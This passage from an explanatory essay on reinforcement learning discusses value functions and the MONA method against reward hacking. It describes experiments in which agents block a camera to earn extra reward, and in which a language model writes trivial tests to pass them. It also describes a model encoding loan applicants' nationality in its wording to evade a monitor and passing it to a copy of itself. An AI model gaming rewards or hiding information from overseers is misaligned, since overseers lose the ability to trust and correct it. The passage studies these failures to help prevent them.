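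This does not refute Byrnes, because PPO's critic never chooses actions. In the architecture Byrnes describes, the value function accepts or rejects each plan, so its errors would affect behaviour directly. Such an agent might also correct those errors, since Byrnes's earlier post, *My AGI Threat Model*, assumes that the value function keeps learning after deployment. How much a critic reveals about an agent's goals therefore depends on how the agent uses the critic and whether the agent is still learning.

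### Accurate values for a bad reward

If the reward is wrong, a more accurate value function only makes the agent better at pursuing it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *MONA* with a gridworld called Camera Dropbox. The agent should push only one of two boxes into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera sees a box go in. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box and a penalty of 0.01 for each step. It can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

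The second box adds 1 to the total reward, so without discounting, blocking the camera increases the total if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the agent's values with value iteration on a table, which uses no noisy samples or neural network. When the agent planned far enough ahead, it blocked the camera. Its values were correct for the reward as written, so a better estimator would not have changed its behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues also note that reward hacking can occur even when generalization is perfect.

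Their remedy is to shorten the agent's horizon. Instead of maximizing the whole return, an agent trained with MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) takes the action that maximizes

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The foresight comes from the overseer instead of from the agent's own experience of what follows.

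In the corridor, the overseer might set the approval for each move to the discounted true value of the square it leads to. In square 2, moving right then earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 and moving left earns 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. In square 3, moving right earns the exit's reward of 10 and moving left earns an approval of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The agent goes right from both squares and reaches the better exit without estimating any future reward itself. In Camera Dropbox, an overseer who doesn't see the point of blocking the camera gives no approval for it. The move earns nothing immediately, so the agent has no reason to learn it.

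Farquhar and colleagues also tested MONA on two tasks with a language model. In one, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, even if they covered little of the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write very simple tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, where each step's reward affected only that step, the model earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

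In the other task, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The data were constructed so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities, which let it use nationality without alerting a monitor. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

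Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model received more reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still hid nationality in its wording instead of mentioning it. The researchers suggest that the model already tended not to mention nationality, so it rarely tried the behaviour that the reversed reward would have reinforced. This supports Turner's claim that the effect of a reward depends on what the agent already does.

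MONA has several costs and limits:

- It gives up strategies that the overseer would not recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues cite a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts first took for a blunder.
- It relies on the overseer's foresight. In Camera Dropbox, an agent with noisier approvals needed a longer horizon to do the task, though even with a lot of noise some horizons gave good performance without reward hacking.
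- It doesn't prevent reward hacking in a single step, such as writing code that simply contains the expected test answers.
- Approval must not depend on what actually happened. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the agent learned to pass nationality to that copy.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they judged the risks from those systems to be limited.

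A horizon of one step also removes bootstrapping, and with it any accumulated value bias. So if an agent stops misbehaving when its horizon is shortened, the misbehavior may have come from either a bad reward or biased value estimates. This ambiguity doesn't arise in Camera Dropbox because its values were exact.

### What belongs to the specification

An agent's goal depends not only on the reward function but also on the data and training environments, the way episodes end, and the value estimator. With the reward held fixed, the choice of training levels determined whether CoinRun agents went for the coin. The point where recordings stopped helped produce the survival instinct of pessimistic offline agents. In the VC-PPO experiments, the critic's initialization determined whether a language model's answers collapsed.

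Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. The second part is a value estimate, and an agent that plans ahead can exploit it. For example, the approvals in the corridor guide a myopic agent to the exit, but an ordinary agent that received them as rewards would get a higher return by walking back and forth between squares 2 and 3 forever. It would collect 9 and 8.1 in turn, for a return of 85.7, compared with 18 for leaving.

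Agents can make the same mistake without a designer causing it. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect keys and use them to open chests, but rewarded it only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. A high value for keys was correct in training, and no estimator could have learned from the training mazes that spare keys are worthless.

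Changing the estimator can change the agent's goal even if the reward stays the same. After replacing one critic with two, or changing λ or the treatment of time limits, designers should therefore repeat their tests of behaviour in new situations, as they would after changing the reward. Comparing training scores is not enough, because agents with different goals can earn the same reward in training. The estimator's effect is also harder to inspect than that of the reward function or the training levels, because finding a bias requires comparing estimates with actual returns, and the bias may change later in training.

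Fixing one part of the specification by adjusting another is risky. The agent that wandered forever overestimated the value of each move by about 0.033, and a designer could stop it by adding a penalty of 0.033 per move, as Thrun and Schwartz proposed. If a colleague later installs an unbiased estimator but leaves the penalty in place, the penalty no longer cancels a bias and the reward is misspecified. For example, the agent might have a choice between taking an exit worth 1 immediately and walking 40 moves to one worth 2. With γ at 0.99, the longer walk is really worth 1.34, but the penalty reduces this to about 0.25, so the agent takes the nearer exit.
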